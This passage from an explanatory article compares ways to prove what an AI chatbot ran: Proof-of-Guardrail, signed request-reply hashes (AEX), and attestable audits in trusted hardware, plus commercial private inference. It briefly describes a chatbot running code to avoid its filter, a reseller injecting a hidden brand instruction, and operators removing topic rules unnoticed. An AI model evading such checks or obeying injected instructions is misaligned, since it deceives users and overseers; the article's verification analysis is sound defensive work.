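where $A$ is the private part of the chatbot and $u$ is a secret random number that stops outsiders from testing guesses about a short prompt. The attestation would also have to list the inner hash. Customers would see that hash change when somebody edited the prompt, and an auditor who had read and approved the prompt could confirm that it was still in use. Jin and colleagues did not build this, and it would not reveal whether an approved prompt was a good one.

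The private part can cause a worse problem if it contains code. OpenClaw can run commands, and one run inside the protected area might let the chatbot avoid the filter. Jin and colleagues recommend limiting the private part to text that the machine can't execute. The guarantee also depends on the public program having no faults that would let such a command through.

### Signing the exchange without special hardware

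Guan's AEX addresses the narrower question of whether a reply belongs to the request the customer sent. The company that runs the service, or another trusted issuer, signs a hash of the request together with a hash of the reply. This doesn't require a trusted execution environment, so it would be easier to add to existing services.

AEX is useful when other companies handle messages on the way. Suppose the garden shop's software sends a request through a reseller, which secretly adds an instruction to recommend a certain brand. If the signed hash covers the whole request as the model's provider received it, the hash won't match the request the shop sent. The shop can also allow certain changes, and the company that makes one signs a receipt for it. AEX also works with streamed replies by linking each fragment's hash to the one before.

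Guan states that AEX does not prove that there were no hidden prompts or show which model weights produced the reply. The provider could add its own instructions after receiving the request and still sign the exchange. If the signer is dishonest, the signature proves only that the signer made the claim. So far, Guan has tested a prototype on simulated services.

For a topic restriction, AEX therefore provides less evidence than Proof-of-Guardrail, but it could help in a dispute. A customer who received a dangerous answer could prove that the company had signed it, so the company couldn't dismiss the exchange as a faked screenshot.

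### Attesting the model and its test results

Schnabl and colleagues built a system for auditing a model rather than a filter. The developer loads a model into a trusted execution environment, and an auditor loads a set of test questions. Both stay encrypted outside that environment, so the auditor can't copy the model and the developer can't train it on the questions. The hardware then signs the result together with hashes of the model and the test.

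When a customer later uses the model, the environment first confirms that it is the one that took the test. Each reply comes with an attestation that ties together

$$\text{Hash}(M),\; x,\; r \;\text{ and }\; R,$$

where $M$ is the model and $R$ is its test result. If the developer retrains the model, its hash changes and the old result no longer applies. An update like the one to GPT-4o in April 2025 would therefore need a new test before customers' software accepted it, although a test without questions on sycophancy would still have missed the fault.

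The attestation reports a score but doesn't guarantee that the score is good. The small Llama model in the experiment gave toxic answers in 2.4% of cases on one test, and its attestations would report that result just as they would a perfect score. A test for toxic answers also doesn't show whether a shop's chatbot discusses only garden tools.

Running the whole model in the protected area was also very slow. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor, so a 200-token reply would take almost two minutes instead of one second. The paper's introduction puts the cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but its table lists $5.80 for 100,000 tokens in the protected area and $0.12 on the graphics processor, a ratio of about 48. The 21.7 ratio matches the one given by the table's price for an ordinary processor without protection.

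The delay came mostly from using a general processor, and newer hardware can protect graphics processors as well. Schnabl and colleagues expected such a system to cost about five times as much as ordinary use. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes a prototype on Nvidia's H100 graphics processor. The prototype's own steps added less than 10% to the model's computing time, not counting the cost of the protected hardware.

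The table compares how the three systems would treat a topic restriction.

| System | What the signature ties together | Whom the user has to trust | If somebody deletes a private topic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Guardrail | Filter program, message and reply | Amazon, and the services that run the models | All checks pass |
| AEX | Request and reply | The company that signs | All checks pass |
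| Attestable audits | Model, test result, message and reply | The hardware's maker, Amazon in the experiment | The design has no private prompt, so the rule would be in the measured code or the user's message |

Attestable audits cover the most, but a company with a secret system prompt could not use them without revealing the prompt or adding a hash of it. With Proof-of-Guardrail, an operator can change the model or the private prompt without repeating an audit, but this also lets someone remove a topic restriction unnoticed.

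### Commercial use by late 2026

No large commercial chatbot is known to have given users proof for each reply that a stated filter ran. Several companies use the same hardware, but for privacy. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Apple, Google and Meta all run AI services designed to keep the hosting company from reading users' data.

Among the companies that sell models to businesses, the Canadian developer Cohere comes closest. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains how customers of one product can confirm which code is running before they send any data. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the company plans to publish that code so auditors can check that it doesn't record or leak conversations. If the published code included a filter, customers could check that too, but Cohere presents the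 feature as protection for their data.

OpenAI is working on safety checks that don't let its staff read customers' messages. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced a preview in August, in which automated systems look for misuse across related conversations and report only the type of activity. The announcement doesn't offer customers proof that a check ran on a particular reply. Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk at a 2026 security conference, Tetali included attestation among the methods that could support safety checks and called the field "an open area of exploration".

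Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that, by November, OpenAI had said it was testing private inference, in which a model answers inside protected hardware. Smaller providers already sell it, and their experience shows how attestation can fail in use. An intruder got into one provider's server, which was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At another provider, the hardware worked as intended, but an attacker exploited a fault in the software it was protecting.

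The attestation can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a flaw in Meta's service that could have let an attacker read messages while the attestation still appeared valid. Meta fixed it by making the measurement cover the part of the system that the attacker could have altered.
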